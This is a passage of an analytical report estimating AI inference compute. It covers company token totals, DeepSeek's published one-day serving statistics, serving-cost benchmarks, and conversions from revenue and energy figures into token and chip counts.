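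By this index, the capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their total peak arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold. One GB300, a later Blackwell chip, counts as eight H200s on the index, although its peak speed is only about two and a half times as high. As a result, 100,000 GB300s and 253,000 H200s amount to the same number of H100-equivalents, but by this index the GB300s could serve about three times as many agents.

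The index describes what the hardware should be able to do, without accounting for how mature the software is. When Epoch AI checked it on a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered only about half the predicted output. The workload is also extreme, and short chatbot conversations would probably favour the newer chips less. Still, H100-equivalents seem to understate how fast developers' capacity to run agents grows as they replace Hopper chips with Blackwell ones.

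### The divisions that companies have published

Companies have occasionally published figures that separate training from inference. Google reported that inference used 60% of its machine-learning energy from 2019 to 2021. Researchers at Meta reported in 2022 that the company devoted roughly 10% of the power capacity of its AI machines to experimentation, 20% to training and 70% to inference. In February 2024 Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, estimated that about 40% of the company's data-centre revenue over the previous year had come from chips for inference.

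These numbers measure different things. Google's measures energy use, so an idle chip adds little to it, while Meta's measures capacity, which includes a chip whether or not it is busy. Nvidia's covers one year's sales, not all the chips in use, and depends on how Nvidia believed its customers would use the chips they bought. A customer could buy a chip for training and use it for serving a year later.

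The bigger problem is that the Google and Meta figures describe years before ChatGPT, when much of the work was ranking search results, posts and advertisements. A recommendation system runs whenever someone opens a page, and it may score many possible posts each time. Meta has said its systems make trillions of recommendations a day. Each one takes little compute compared with writing a long answer, and every click gives the company new training data. The split between training and inference therefore depends on how often people load pages and how often the company retrains its models.

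The compute a language model uses on a single request, by contrast, can vary enormously with the length of the text and the amount of reasoning. A company-wide average could hide the difference between recommendation systems and language models. If a company used half its chips for each, and inference took 80% of the recommendation half and 40% of the language-model half, it would report 60% overall. A reader who applied that 60% to the language models would overstate the share they use for inference by half.

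Serving users took about 40% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 and at most 34% of Anthropic's in the first half of 2026. Neither figure includes the inference the companies ran for themselves.

### Projections for 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, puts inference at 60% to 80% of the compute in reported allocations. It projects that frontier developers will increase both training and inference compute about four- to fivefold a year until 2030, so neither would displace the other.

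The projection extends Epoch AI's argument for comparable spending, so it assumes that developers can still trade training compute against inference compute. It also assumes that investment keeps growing. A shortage of power at large training sites could shift compute towards inference, but Epoch AI expects no shortage severe enough to stop training compute from growing on trend before 2030.

The report's growth rates are hard to reconcile over that period. It projects that the largest training runs will use 1,000 times more compute by 2030, while the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.3-fold a year, or about 64-fold over five years. It also estimates that a frontier training run uses about 2.5% of the world's capacity while under way. On these figures, a single run in 2030 would need about 39% of the world's AI chips, unless it lasted longer or used its chips more efficiently. If inference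 at the same developers grew as fast, there might not be enough chips for both training and inference.

The supply of chips has since grown faster. Epoch AI later estimated that the world's stock tripled in 2025, and its *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock kept tripling, a training run in 2030 would need only about 10% of it. Whether training and inference can grow together therefore depends much more on how many chips the industry makes than on how developers prefer to divide them.

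Consultants expect inference to overtake training during the same period. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* forecasts that inference will take more than half of all AI compute by 2030. ABI Research's *Cloud AI Inference Workload Capacity Consumption to Surpass Training by 2033* (2026) puts the crossover in cloud data centres three years later. It forecasts 46 gigawatts for inference and 36 for training in 2035, a 56% share for inference. That is below the 60% Google reported for 2019 to 2021, so the forecasts disagree with the older figures about the past as well as the future. Different definitions may explain some of the disagreement, since ABI Research covers only cloud computing and counts fine-tuning, in which businesses adapt existing models to their own needs, as training. Fine-tuning makes up more than half of its training figure for 2035.

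The 2025 starting point of ABI Research's forecast also looks low. The firm expects inference to grow 42% a year, and working backwards from 46 gigawatts at that rate gives about 1.4 gigawatts in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 3.3 gigawatts at the end of that year, nearly all of it rented from cloud companies. If they used 40% of it for inference, they would account for 1.3 of the 1.4 gigawatts, leaving almost nothing for all other cloud customers worldwide.

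## Token totals announced by companies and governments

By spring 2026, Google was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) tokens a month, according to its chief executive's speech *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026). Token totals count work that models did, so they avoid the guesses about idle chips that weaken estimates based on chips and power. But Google doesn't say which kinds of token it counts, and other companies are no clearer. Token totals are fairly good evidence of growth within one company, but poor evidence of how companies compare or how much people use AI.

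### The announcements

Google publishes two series of token counts. The first is a monthly total "across our surfaces", which means all its products and presumably its APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. The second is the number of tokens processed per minute through the APIs alone.

The *I/O 2026* speech gives the monthly totals for spring 2024, 2025 and 2026. The earnings remarks of Pichai (2025) give those for June and October 2025, along with the first API rate. Later API rates come from Pichai's *Q4 earnings call*, *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) and *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). The newest rate is from his statement of 28 October 2026, which Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) reproduces.

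In its July 2025 earnings call, Microsoft gave a yearly total for Foundry, its platform for building on AI models. Tunguz (2025), a blog post by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, quotes Microsoft's earlier quarterly figure and relays one from Together AI, which runs openly released models for customers. The other figures come from OpenAI's developer conference in October 2025, ByteDance's cloud division in December 2025 and China's National Data Administration in March 2026.

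| Date | Source of the traffic | Figure announced | Over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Google, all surfaces | 9.7 trillion a month | 9.7 trillion |
| May 2025 | Google, all surfaces | about 480 trillion a month | 480 trillion |
| June 2025 | Google, all surfaces | 980 trillion a month | 980 trillion |
| October 2025 | Google, all surfaces | over 1.3 quadrillion a month | 1,300 trillion |
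| May 2026 | Google, all surfaces | over 3.2 quadrillion a month | 3,200 trillion |
| October 2025 | Google, APIs | 7 billion a minute | 302 trillion |
| February 2026 | Google, APIs | over 10 billion a minute | 432 trillion |
| April 2026 | Google, APIs | over 16 billion a minute | 691 trillion |
| May 2026 | Google, APIs | about 19 billion a minute | 821 trillion |
| July 2026 | Google, APIs | about 22 billion a minute | 950 trillion |
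| October 2026 | Google, APIs | nearly 32 billion a minute | 1,382 trillion |
| May 2026 | Google, internal developer tools | over 3 trillion a day | 90 trillion |
| March 2025 | Microsoft Foundry APIs | 50 trillion in the month | 50 trillion |
| Year to June 2025 | Microsoft Foundry APIs | over 500 trillion in the year | 41 trillion |
| September 2025 | Together AI, open models | 2 trillion a day | 60 trillion |
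| October 2025 | OpenAI, API | 6 billion a minute | 259 trillion |
| December 2025 | ByteDance, Doubao models | over 50 trillion a day | 1,500 trillion |
| March 2026 | China, national total | 140 trillion a day | 4,200 trillion |

None of these announcements separates input from output, or gives the number of cached or reasoning tokens. Which tokens are counted can change the total more than tenfold, as in the earlier example of a programmer's two questions about some code. The period covered is often unclear too. Google's chart labels the latest monthly total May 2026, but Pichai announced it on 19 May, so it can't cover the whole month. It could be April's total, the total for the previous 30 days or a projection from a shorter period.

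### What Google's total seems to contain

At 19 billion tokens a minute, Google's APIs would process about 820 trillion tokens in 30 days (19 billion × 60 × 24 × 30). That is 26% of the 3.2 quadrillion total, assuming Google counts tokens the same way in both figures. The same calculation for October 2025 gives 23%. The API share barely changed in seven months, while the total grew to about two and a half times its October level.

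The remaining three-quarters, about 2.4 quadrillion tokens a month, presumably went through Search, the Gemini app and Google's other products. AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Search, had over 2.5 billion monthly users. Even divided among all those users, the tokens would come to about 32,000 per person per day, or roughly 24,000 words. Hardly anyone reads or writes that much with an AI model, so most of these tokens must be text that people never see, such as web pages a model reads before summarising them, hidden reasoning, or background work that no user requested. Google hasn't published the proportions.

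The figure for internal developer tools is more informative, because companies rarely publish anything about internal inference. Pichai said that Google's staff used half a trillion tokens a day through these tools in March 2026 and over three trillion by 19 May. The May figure was about 11% of the API traffic and, if the monthly total includes it, 3% of the total. It is a minimum for Google's internal inference, since generating training data and running research experiments presumably happen outside these tools. Chan and colleagues want companies to report changes like this sixfold rise in about two months, and Anthropic's stock-market filing would not have revealed such a change.

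Google also reported that over 375 cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the year to May 2026, and that nearly 500 had done so by July. These counts give only a very low minimum for total usage. Five hundred customers at a trillion tokens each come to 500 trillion tokens in a year, and by July Google's APIs were processing that many every 16 days.

### Comparing companies and countries

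On Tunguz's figures, Google was processing about 20 times as many tokens a day as Microsoft Foundry, but he calculated 574 times. Microsoft processed 50 trillion tokens in March 2025, or about 1.7 trillion a day. He mistook the 1.7 trillion for the monthly total and divided by 30 again. The corrected number doesn't support his suggestion that AI agents made up less than 1% of AI inference on Microsoft's cloud.

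Even a ratio of 20 is too high, because it compares Google's total for June with Microsoft's for March. Using the total Google announced in May halves the ratio to about 10. Google's figure also covers all its products, while Microsoft described its own as "just" the tokens from Foundry's APIs, which excludes Copilot. If APIs carried 23% of Google's traffic that spring, as they did in October, Google's API traffic was about twice Foundry's.

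Comparisons of large customers can go wrong in the same way. *Google's 52x AI Growth* (Tunguz, 2026) compares nearly 350 Google customers that each processed more than 100 billion tokens with 250 Microsoft customers that each expected to pass a trillion in a year, and calls Microsoft's threshold ten times higher. But the quoted Google statement gives no period. If the 100 billion was for one month, Google's threshold would be equivalent to 1.2 trillion tokens a year, which is higher than Microsoft's.

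OpenAI and Google gave more comparable figures in October 2025, when both announced API rates, of 6 billion and 7 billion tokens a minute respectively. OpenAI's figure excludes ChatGPT and presumably customers who reach its models through Microsoft. The two companies might also treat cached tokens differently, which alone could easily reverse their order. The announcements therefore show that the two APIs were similar in size but don't establish which was larger.

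China's total is harder to interpret. It was 140 trillion tokens a day, or 4.2 quadrillion in 30 days, which is 31% more than Google announced two months later. The two totals are not a reliable comparison of AI use, because it is unclear what the Chinese figure counts. It may add up reports from several companies, and outsiders can't tell whether it counts some traffic more than once. For example, if an app sends a million tokens to a model on another company's cloud, and the app's owner, the model's developer and the cloud company each report them, the national total rises by three million. The total could also leave out models that businesses run on their own machines, and it is unclear whether it includes the foreign customers of Chinese companies.

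### Do token totals measure use?

When Google announced that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, critics said the number mostly reflected how much computation its systems were doing. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* called it "mostly window dressing" and attributed the high count to reasoning models, which can go through dozens of steps to answer a message as simple as "Hi". It added that the total probably includes video, images and audio, which Google doesn't report separately.

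The main evidence is a comparison by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It found that Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens as the previous version, according to The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May’s total*. If requests that made up 6% of Google's tokens moved to a model that used 17 times as many, the total would nearly double without any additional requests.

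That calculation probably exaggerates the effect. Reasoning lengthens a model's output but not the question or any attached documents. If output was only a tenth of all tokens, about 63% of the traffic would have to move to the new model to double the total. The 17-fold ratio presumably comes from difficult test questions, and everyday requests may need much less reasoning. Reasoning models could plausibly explain much of the jump in mid-2025, but Google hasn't released the data needed to determine how much.

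Google's figures suggest that its token total can also understate growth in use of the Gemini app, its best-known AI product. Pichai said that queries in the app tripled between the second and third quarters of 2025, but Google's token total rose by only about a third between June and October. If the average length of queries and answers stayed the same, and traffic elsewhere didn't shrink, the app accounted for at most about a sixth of Google's tokens in June.

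The Decoder also contrasts the token total with Google's environmental report, which puts a typical text request in the Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours. The report leaves out heavier uses such as document analysis and video, and The Decoder doubts that its typical request involves a reasoning model. The two figures are compatible because the token total covers everything Google runs, not just a single ordinary request. Using them to estimate Google's total energy use would require knowing how many tokens a typical request takes.

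Tokens also don't measure computing effort very well, because the computation per token varies with model size and caching. Software improvements also raise the number of tokens a chip can produce. Microsoft said in 2025 that it was getting 90% more tokens from the same chips than a year earlier, so its total could have nearly doubled without new hardware.

The best argument for using token totals is that they show growth within one company as long as its definitions stay the same. Counting cached tokens every year inflates all of a company's totals, but not necessarily their growth. It would inflate growth if customers began to send much longer documents repeatedly, as coding agents do. Other Google data support the argument for the most recent year. Between May 2025 and May 2026, Google's token total grew 6.7-fold, while daily requests in the Gemini app grew more than sevenfold. The app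 is only part of the traffic, but its figures suggest that people were making many more requests, not just receiving longer answers.

It is less certain that the definitions have stayed the same. In October 2025 Pichai described the API rate as "direct API use by our customers". By May 2026 he was referring to "our model APIs", which could also include requests from Google's own staff. Google's internal developer tools were then using about 2.1 billion tokens a minute. If Google had begun to count those tokens, they would explain about two-thirds of the increase from 16 billion to 19 billion. There is no evidence that it did, and in July Pichai compared the new rate directly with April's, which is consistent with an unchanged definition.

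### How the timing of announcements distorts growth

Google announces its monthly total at irregular intervals, which may make its growth look more erratic than it is. The table below assumes that each total except June's covers the last full month before the announcement.

| Period | Months | Growth | Added per month | Growth at that pace for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 to April 2025 | 12 | 49-fold | 39 trillion | 49-fold |
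| April to June 2025 | 2 | 2.0-fold | 250 trillion | 72-fold |
| June to September 2025 | 3 | 1.3-fold | 107 trillion | 3.1-fold |
| September 2025 to April 2026 | 7 | 2.5-fold | 271 trillion | 4.7-fold |

The second row depends heavily on the dates. The Decoder reported that the June total was double May's. But Google had announced the earlier figure on 20 May, before the month was over, so the doubling may well have taken two months. If it took one, the total would grow 5,200-fold in a year at the same pace.

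The Decoder noted in October 2025 that growth had already slowed, and the published figures supported this. Growth then picked up again. Without Google's June total, neither change would have been visible, and growth would have appeared to run at an 11-fold annual pace until September and a 4.7-fold pace afterwards. If Google had announced totals only once a year, in May, the record would show 49-fold growth followed by 6.7-fold growth. That looks like a sharp slowdown, but the increase in tokens was nearly six times larger in the second year.

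The API rates are more regular, but they have a similar problem. Google announced 16 billion tokens a minute in late April 2026, 19 billion about three weeks later and 22 billion in July. If each figure describes the day it was announced, the first increase equals 20-fold growth a year and the second only 2.3-fold. But the April and July figures came from earnings calls, which review the previous quarter. If they describe the end of March and the end of June, both increases equal about 3.6-fold growth a year.

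Rounding can also produce false changes. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) lists the API rate for five consecutive quarters, and the figures imply growth of 43%, 60%, 38% and 45%. The jump to 60% may be an effect of rounding, because the figure for the end of 2025 was "over 10 billion". If the exact rate was 10.6 billion, growth was 51% in both of the first two intervals. Rounding could also explain why Google gives the last increase as 40% rather than 45%. The rate may have risen from just under 22.5 billion to 31.5 billion, which Google could fairly describe as about 22 billion and nearly 32 billion.

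Microsoft said in April 2025 that Foundry had processed just over 100 trillion tokens from January to March, five times as many as in the same quarter a year earlier. In July it reported over 500 trillion for the fiscal year to June, more than seven times the previous year's total. These growth rates cover periods of different lengths, so they don't show on their own that growth accelerated. The totals are better evidence, because Foundry must have processed nearly 200 trillion tokens from April to June unless an earlier quarter that fiscal year was busier than January to March.

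A doubtful starting figure can distort a growth estimate even more. Tunguz gets the 52-fold growth in his post's title by comparing Google's API traffic in early 2026 with 8.3 trillion tokens a month in December 2024, a figure for which he gives no source. He also calls the later figure of 430 trillion "annualized", although 10 billion tokens a minute adds up to that many in a month. Google's own statements support an increase of only about 4.6-fold, though over a later period, from October 2025 to October 2026.

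Companies also choose when to stop publishing token totals. Google gave no monthly total in its July 2026 remarks or in the October statements that Search Engine Roundtable reproduces. If APIs still carried 23% to 26% of its traffic in October, its monthly total had reached 5.4 to 5.9 quadrillion tokens, but that share is five months old. Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom* reports chief executive Satya Nadella's October statement that Foundry's revenue had more than tripled in a year, but gives no token total. Revenue could have tripled because customers used more tokens, paid more for each one or switched to more expensive models.

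## What serving costs and prices reveal about volume

An outsider who knows a company's revenue and average price per token can work out how many tokens it sold. With the size of the model and the efficiency of the chips, they can also work out how much compute those tokens took. The arithmetic is simple, but companies rarely publish the inputs, and plausible guesses for a single input can differ enough to change the answer tenfold. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, published enough data about one day of serving in early 2025 to test these calculations.

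### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model handles a request in two stages. It reads the whole prompt in one parallel pass, called prefill, and then writes the answer token by token, called decode. By the 2N rule, each token takes the same amount of arithmetic in either stage. But prefill can fetch the model's parameters from memory once for thousands of prompt tokens, while decode has to fetch them again at every step.

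Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a model that fits on one chip and handles short texts. The chip can fetch and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

time per step = the larger of (p × N / B) and (2 × N × b / C)

Here p is the number of bytes per parameter, N is the number of parameters, B is the number of bytes the chip can read per second, b is the batch size (the number of requests the chip serves together), and C is the chip's peak operations per second.

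An H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it needs about 9 milliseconds to read the weights of a model with 30 billion parameters stored at one byte each. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.03 milliseconds. With a single user, the chip runs at 0.3% of its peak arithmetic speed. With 30 users served together, each read of the weights produces 30 tokens in the same 9 milliseconds, and utilisation rises to 10%. At about 295 users, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. Beyond that, adding users slows everyone down without making tokens cheaper.

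Batching can't share all of the memory traffic. Each conversation has its own store of intermediate results, called the KV cache, and the model rereads all of it for every new token. As *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains, memory speed limits this rereading at any batch size, and the cost grows with the length of the text. Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *Token-as-a-Utility*, write the bytes a chip must read per output token as

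W / n + K

where W is the size of the parameters, n the number of requests in the batch and K the size of one request's cache. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with about 2,000 tokens of context, they calculate that raising the batch from 1 to 70 makes an output token 22.5 times cheaper. It would be 70 times cheaper if K were zero.

Reusing a cache across requests saves only part of the cost of repeated text, because the model skips prefill for that text but still rereads the stored results as it writes. Aun and colleagues calculate that, with a 420-token answer, a cached input token costs 64% as much as a new one, and they measured 58% in a hardware test. Their formula gives about 18% for a 50-token answer and 94% for a 4,000-token one. These numbers come from a small model on workstation cards, and models that store less per token would save more. Vendors often charge 5% to 10% of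 the normal price for cached input, so the price of output has to cover some of the cost of serving cached input.

Models that use only some of their parameters for each token also gain less from batching. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that different users' tokens need different parts of the model, so a large batch may have to fetch nearly all of it. Aun and colleagues measured this on gpt-oss-20b and found that each step fetched 4.1 gigabytes for one request and 13.2 gigabytes for 64. The amount fetched per request therefore fell 20-fold, compared with the 64-fold drop expected for a model that uses all its parameters for every token.

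Providers have other ways to reduce serving costs, and *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists several that Google uses. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, which makes decode a little more like prefill. The large model does extra arithmetic on rejected drafts but needs fewer fetches from memory, so operations per token can rise while chip time per token falls.

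### From tokens to chips

All of these effects end up in a single number, utilisation, when an outsider converts tokens into chips:

chips = tokens per second × 2N / (peak speed × utilisation)

Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month come to about 1.23 billion a second. Processing them with a model that has 10 billion active parameters would take about 62,000 H100-equivalents, and a model with 100 billion would take about 620,000. Both figures assume that the chips process every token from scratch and run at 20% of an H100's peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Google doesn't publish the size of its models, and that alone makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of ten.

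If utilisation could be anywhere from 5% to 40%, the range widens to between 31,000 and 2.5 million. If half the tokens came from a cache and needed hardly any new arithmetic, every figure would fall by about half.

Google also runs many models, so N has to be an average weighted by tokens. If a model with 10 billion active parameters processed 90% of the tokens and one with 200 billion processed the other 10%, the average would be 29 billion, which implies about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The large model would account for more than two-thirds of the compute. An outsider would therefore need to know each model's traffic as well as its size.

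### DeepSeek's account of one day

DeepSeek's figures cover every request to its V3 and R1 models through its website, app and API in the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives the detailed statistics, and The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI* reports the main ones.

| Quantity | Over the 24 hours |
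|---|---|
| Input tokens | 608 billion |
| Input tokens read from cache | 342 billion (56.3%) |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Nvidia H800 chips in use, average | 1,814 |
| Nvidia H800 chips in use, peak | 2,224 |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $87,072 |
| Theoretical revenue at R1's prices | $562,027 |

Excluding cached tokens, the models processed 434 billion tokens, using 37 billion active parameters for each. This used about 10% of the chips' peak computing speed, taking the H100's peak because the H800 matches it in 8-bit arithmetic. An outsider who applied the formula and assumed 20% utilisation would have predicted about 940 chips, roughly half the true number. If they had also counted the cached tokens by mistake, they would have predicted about 1,680, which is close to the true number only because overestimating utilisation and overcounting tokens nearly cancel out.

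DeepSeek's account also shows that decode takes more hardware per token than prefill. It reported that a machine with eight H800s handled about 73,700 input tokens a second in prefill, including cached ones, or 14,800 output tokens a second in decode. At those speeds, the day's input would occupy 96 machines and its output 131, matching the reported average of about 227 in total. Decode therefore used 58% of the chips to produce 22% of the tokens. By the 2N rule, utilisation was about 15% in prefill and 7% in decode. A service whose models write long chains of reasoning will need more chips than one that handles the same number of tokens but mostly reads documents.

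DeepSeek used all its machines to serve users during the day and moved some of them to research and training at night. This is direct evidence that a developer can shift chips between uses within hours, at least on a small scale. At its busiest, DeepSeek needed 23% more chips for serving than it did on average.

DeepSeek's throughput per chip lets an outsider estimate how many chips another company would need without guessing utilisation. Each H800 handled about 428 million tokens a day, including cached ones. At that rate, Google's monthly token total would take about 250,000 H800s. This estimate assumes that Google's mix of model sizes, cached text and long answers resembles DeepSeek's, but Google's many short Search summaries may well need only a smaller model.

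The money figures are less informative than the chip figures. DeepSeek calculated revenue as though it had charged R1's list price for every token, which gave a theoretical profit of 545% of the cost of the chips, or about 85% of revenue. Actual revenue was "substantially lower" because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek's 'Theoretical' Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) notes that the calculation also appears to leave out research and development. The cost was partly hypothetical too, because DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour.

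### The same model at different costs

Other groups have since measured how fast they can serve DeepSeek's openly released models. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test on 96 H100s in which each eight-chip machine processed 52,300 input tokens or generated 22,300 output tokens a second, for prompts of 2,000 tokens. Output was 50% faster than DeepSeek's, which is plausible because DeepSeek's average context was longer, at about 5,000 tokens. The test makes DeepSeek's claimed speeds credible. LMSYS puts the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, but that leaves out the cost of reading the prompts, because at $2 per chip-hour the machines generating output account for the full $0.20.

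The more recent figures come from InferenceX, an open benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs. They show how much the cost rises when each user gets faster service, which requires smaller batches. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能* gives the cost per million tokens for prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each.

| Speed for each user | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 42 tokens a second | $1.36 | $0.11 |
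| 71 tokens a second | $4.86 | $0.54 |
| 100 tokens a second | $15.70 | $1.09 |

A provider that gives users a little over twice the speed therefore pays about 12 times as much per token on H100s. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T · 每美元性能* shows the same tradeoff for a 2026 model, with the cost on B200s rising from $0.20 at 50 tokens a second to $5.69 at 138.

These costs also imply how many tokens each chip produces. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning an H100 costs $1.30 an hour, so a cost of $1.36 per million tokens means the chip produces about 266 tokens a second. DeepSeek got 1,850 tokens a second from each H800 in decode, but each user received only 20 to 22, half the speed in the table's first row. A B200, at $1.95 an hour, would produce about 4,900 tokens a second, 18 times as many as the H100. A Blackwell chip's rated speed is only about two and a half times the H100's, so no single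 utilisation figure suits a fleet that mixes both.

Software also affects how many chips a provider needs, especially for new models. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* reports that engineers made DeepSeek V4 run more than 100 times faster on AMD's chips within 26 days of its release. An estimate based on launch-week speed could therefore greatly overstate the number of chips needed a month later.

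These benchmarks can't replace a provider's own figures. Fixed prompts leave out most of the benefit of caching, so SemiAnalysis has added a test, described in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, that replays real coding-agent sessions in which most of each request comes from cache. SemiAnalysis also warns in *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* that results for systems with separate prefill and decode chips count the cost of one group of chips at a time, so they aren't directly comparable with results for other systems.

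### From revenue to tokens

The price method divides revenue by the average price per token, so it needs no data about chips. A company with $1 billion in revenue sold 1 quadrillion tokens if customers paid an average of $1 per million, but only 100 trillion if they paid $10.

Usage-based billing brought in 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $13 billion. At $1 to $10 per million tokens, that means between 1.3 and 13 quadrillion tokens in six months, or roughly 220 trillion to 2.2 quadrillion a month. Paid usage of Claude could have been between 7% and 68% of the monthly total Google announced that spring. Serving costs don't narrow the range, because Anthropic's cost of revenue implies at most about $0.18 per million tokens at the highest volume and $1.83 at the lowest, and the benchmarks make both plausible.

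Published price lists don't show the average price paid per token, partly because customers often pay less than the list price. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* covers a public example from May 2026. Dividing revenue from discounted sales by the old price would give only a quarter of the actual token count. Discounts for large customers are usually private, and customers who reserve capacity in advance pay for it even when they don't use it.

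Resale through cloud companies distorts revenue in a similar way. Under its old arrangement with Microsoft, OpenAI received 20% of sales, so each dollar it booked represented five dollars of sales. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has received no share of that revenue since the deal was renegotiated in April 2026. OpenAI's revenue therefore no longer includes the tokens its models generate for Microsoft's customers.

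With subscriptions, revenue barely depends on how many tokens customers use. Two people who each pay $20 a month provide the same revenue, even if one uses 100,000 tokens and the other 50 million. Free users generate tokens but no revenue. Some newer subscriptions do specify a number of tokens. Aun and colleagues note that China's three mobile operators sell monthly token allowances, much like mobile data. But an allowance sets only a maximum, and outsiders don't know how much of it customers use, though the operator does.

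DeepSeek's one-day figures show how much free use and discounts can lower an estimate of tokens based on revenue, because the true token count is public. At R1's prices, its theoretical revenue was $0.72 per million tokens. If customers had paid for only a third of the tokens, at half R1's prices on average, DeepSeek would have earned about $94,000, slightly more than the assumed cost of its chips. Dividing that revenue by $0.72 per million tokens would give an estimate of 129 billion tokens, a sixth of the 776 billion its models actually handled.

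Caching lowers the average price per token even when every customer pays the list price. R1 cost $0.14 per million cached input tokens, $0.55 per million uncached input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. An analyst who knew the day's theoretical revenue and its ratio of input to output tokens, but assumed that no input was cached, would have estimated 621 billion tokens, 20% too few.

The error is larger for coding agents, which send the same files repeatedly. If an agent reads 100 tokens for each one it writes, and 95% of its input is cached, R1's prices average $0.18 per million tokens. A billion dollars then buys 5.5 quadrillion tokens, compared with 1.4 quadrillion at the average price for DeepSeek's day of traffic. If a company's customers switched from chatbots to agents, it could report four times as many tokens at the same prices with no increase in revenue.

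Estimating how much compute a company's revenue paid for requires knowing its profit margin. Sacra's *DeepSeek's cache-driven API advantage* puts gross margins at about 50% for Fireworks and 45% for Together AI, which run open models for customers. Sacra is an investment research firm, so these figures are weaker evidence than company accounts, but they fit with Erdil's finding that providers of two open Llama models charged less than twice the rental cost of the chips. Anthropic's margin was 85% in the first half of 2026. A company with a 50% margin spends $5 of every $10 in revenue on serving, while one with an 85% margin spends $1.50, so using the wrong margin could more than triple the estimate of compute.

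Epoch AI, for example, estimated cloud companies' sales of Claude from the share of revenue Anthropic paid them, reportedly $360 million in 2025 and about half the gross margin on those sales. Epoch AI assumed a margin of 40% to 80%, so the clouds would have kept 20% to 40% of the revenue, and their sales would have been between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. It settled on roughly $1 billion, which implies a margin near the high end, and concluded that serving those customers took about 10% of Anthropic's compute. At a 40% margin, sales would have been nearly twice as large, and each dollar of sales would have required more compute.

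In a simulation by Aun and colleagues, token prices were a poor guide to how much compute each token took. The simulation covered four open models and five groups of customers, and was calibrated with hardware measurements. At catalogue prices, the group that paid most per unit of chip time paid about five times as much as the group that paid least. The chip time behind each dollar also varied almost fourfold between models, slightly more than if every token had been priced the same. Most of the mismatch came from batch size, which price lists don't include. The test used small models on a few cards, and the mismatch may be smaller for large providers with steadier traffic.

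Prices also change quickly. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) cites an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens between November 2021 and late 2024, about tenfold a year. But that decline applies to customers who keep buying the same quality of answer. Customers who move to each new top model may see no fall in their average price, so converting a company's revenue into tokens using a price that falls tenfold a year would greatly exaggerate the growth in its tokens.

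### Energy per prompt

Energy offers another route from a published unit cost to a total. The 0.24 watt-hours that Google gives for a text prompt in the Gemini apps is the median for May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues, all at Google, measured the power that the machines serving each model drew, added the overhead of the building, and divided by the number of prompts:

energy per prompt = total of (power × time × building overhead) / number of prompts

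The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, the processors and memory beside them 0.06, and idle machines and building overhead 0.02 each. The total includes smaller models that route and check prompts. It excludes training, outside networks, users' devices and, according to Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025), image and video generation.

Estimates of the energy used per prompt depend considerably on what is counted. Elsworth and colleagues got 0.10 watt-hours when they counted only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres. Sam Altman gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT prompt in June 2025 without explaining how OpenAI measured it. Peters (2025) mentions an outside estimate of up to 40 watt-hours for GPT-5 in *How much energy does AI really use*. Google's figure is the best documented of these, but it describes only Google's service.

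Google also calculated the median in an unusual way. It worked out the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and took the average for the model that served the middle prompt. Moving a few percent of prompts from one model to another could therefore change the median a lot. Google says the figure fell 33-fold in a year, including a 23-fold gain from better models and a 1.4-fold gain from busier machines. Mytton notes in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google's paper doesn't specify exactly which models it measured, so readers can't tell how much of the fall came from sending ordinary prompts to a smaller model.

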